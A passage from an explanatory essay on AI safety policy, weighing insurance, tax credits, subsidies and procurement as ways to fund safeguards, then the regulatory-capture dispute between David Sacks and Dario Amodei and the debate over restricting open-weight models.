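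But this works only if the insurer can judge how much the safeguard reduces the risk, which some large insurers say they can't yet do for AI. If the law required insurance before insurers could price the risk, careful firms might pay as much as careless ones or find no cover. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay.

Tax credits move some of the cost to the public. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a credit for safety research, inspired by the American tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. When Congress created that credit in 1983, drug companies had money but were spending it on other things. Arbel thinks the same is true of AI companies. He points out that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team that later received only 1% to 2%.

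He worries most that governments may struggle to tell safety research from work that simply makes models more capable. He answers that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to design elaborate schemes to divert a small subsidy. But a company could simply claim the credit for work it had already planned, such as training a model to follow instructions better. If it had planned to spend $500 million on such work, a 20% credit would pay it $100 million without producing any extra safety. Arbel and a co-author propose audits to deal with this, which would add to the cost.

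A credit would reward buyers who choose certified systems. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on the price of each token. The credit could influence foreign developers without binding them, because they would have to meet the certification standard to compete equally for American customers. He compares it with American tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products.

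The example of the two firms shows how such a credit could help firms compete with free alternatives. When both firms paid 5 per user for a safeguard and users could switch to a product without one, the firms had to absorb 3 of the 5. If the government gave each of their 1,200 users a credit of 3, the firms could charge the full 65 without losing any users. Taxpayers would bear the 3,600 that the firms had absorbed. The credit would not sway someone who wanted a model without safeguards in order to commit a crime.

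A subsidy can also correct a provider's underinvestment. In the ten-client example, moving to the cheapest arrangement for the industry would leave the provider 125 worse off, even with higher fees, and the clients 250 better off. A government could collect a flat levy of 13 from each client and pay the provider 130 to make the change, and every company would gain. The change would save the industry money but would not make its products safer.

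Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* combines credits with escalating penalties for companies that don't comply. The penalties would fund public safety research, so the companies that avoid the alignment tax would pay for work that benefits everyone. But the government could collect penalties only from companies it can find and tax.

As a large customer, a government can demand safeguards in its contracts. Arbel suggests giving companies with good safety records priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Taxpayers may pay more for products with these safeguards, but other customers of the same model could also benefit. This approach offers no incentive to a developer that doesn't want government contracts.

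### Do safety rules protect large companies?

David Sacks, an investor who was the Trump administration's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He argues that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from smaller companies and open-source models. He also says an AI regulator, which he calls a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would make developers queue for approval of new models and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

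Amodei replied in August 2026 that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

Sacks is right that large companies can bear compliance, like any fixed cost, more easily. But a revenue threshold of $500 million exempts small companies from the full duties. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is at most 1% of revenue for any company with those duties. His complaint about queues would apply to a licensing system, but none of the laws described above makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

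But the exemptions that address Sacks's criticism also create one of the gaps in these laws. Lawmakers wanted to protect small companies, so a small company with a highly capable model can avoid the heaviest duties. One solution is to base the duties on what a model can do. A small company would then have few duties until its model became dangerous, but it might then need help paying for the heavier ones. Regulators would also have to test models, which is harder than checking a company's revenue.

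Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, adds that safety rules need not destroy competition. Large chains probably find San Francisco's food safety rules easier to follow, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison supports his point, but AI had fewer competitors to begin with because, unlike restaurants, it needs billions of dollars of computing power. Kahn also notes China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That weakens the claim that only America would be burdened, though labelling costs much less than delaying a model.

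### Should the law restrict open weights?

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they acknowledged that these models carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that open models make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

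Amodei, whose company didn't sign, published a reply days later. He disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him. In August, he said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Each side also has some evidence. Hugging Face's investigators needed an open model when closed ones refused to help, which supports the letter's argument about defence. But researchers can study open models freely and still haven't found a way to train refusals that reliably survive modification.

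The two positions are closer than they appear, because the letter opposes a prohibition and Amodei's August statement doesn't ask for one. A compromise law could require developers to test a modified version of a powerful model before publishing its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to withhold the weights if the results were bad enough. The developer would pay for the tests and any delay, and people who wanted the weights would have to wait.

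A law that applied before a model's weights were released would cover one identifiable company while it still controlled the model, so enforcement wouldn't depend on finding the people who later modified it. The law would still need to cover small developers with dangerous models. It also couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, though a government could make it harder for local businesses to use them. A ban on publishing weights would have the same limit and would also take open models away from legitimate users.
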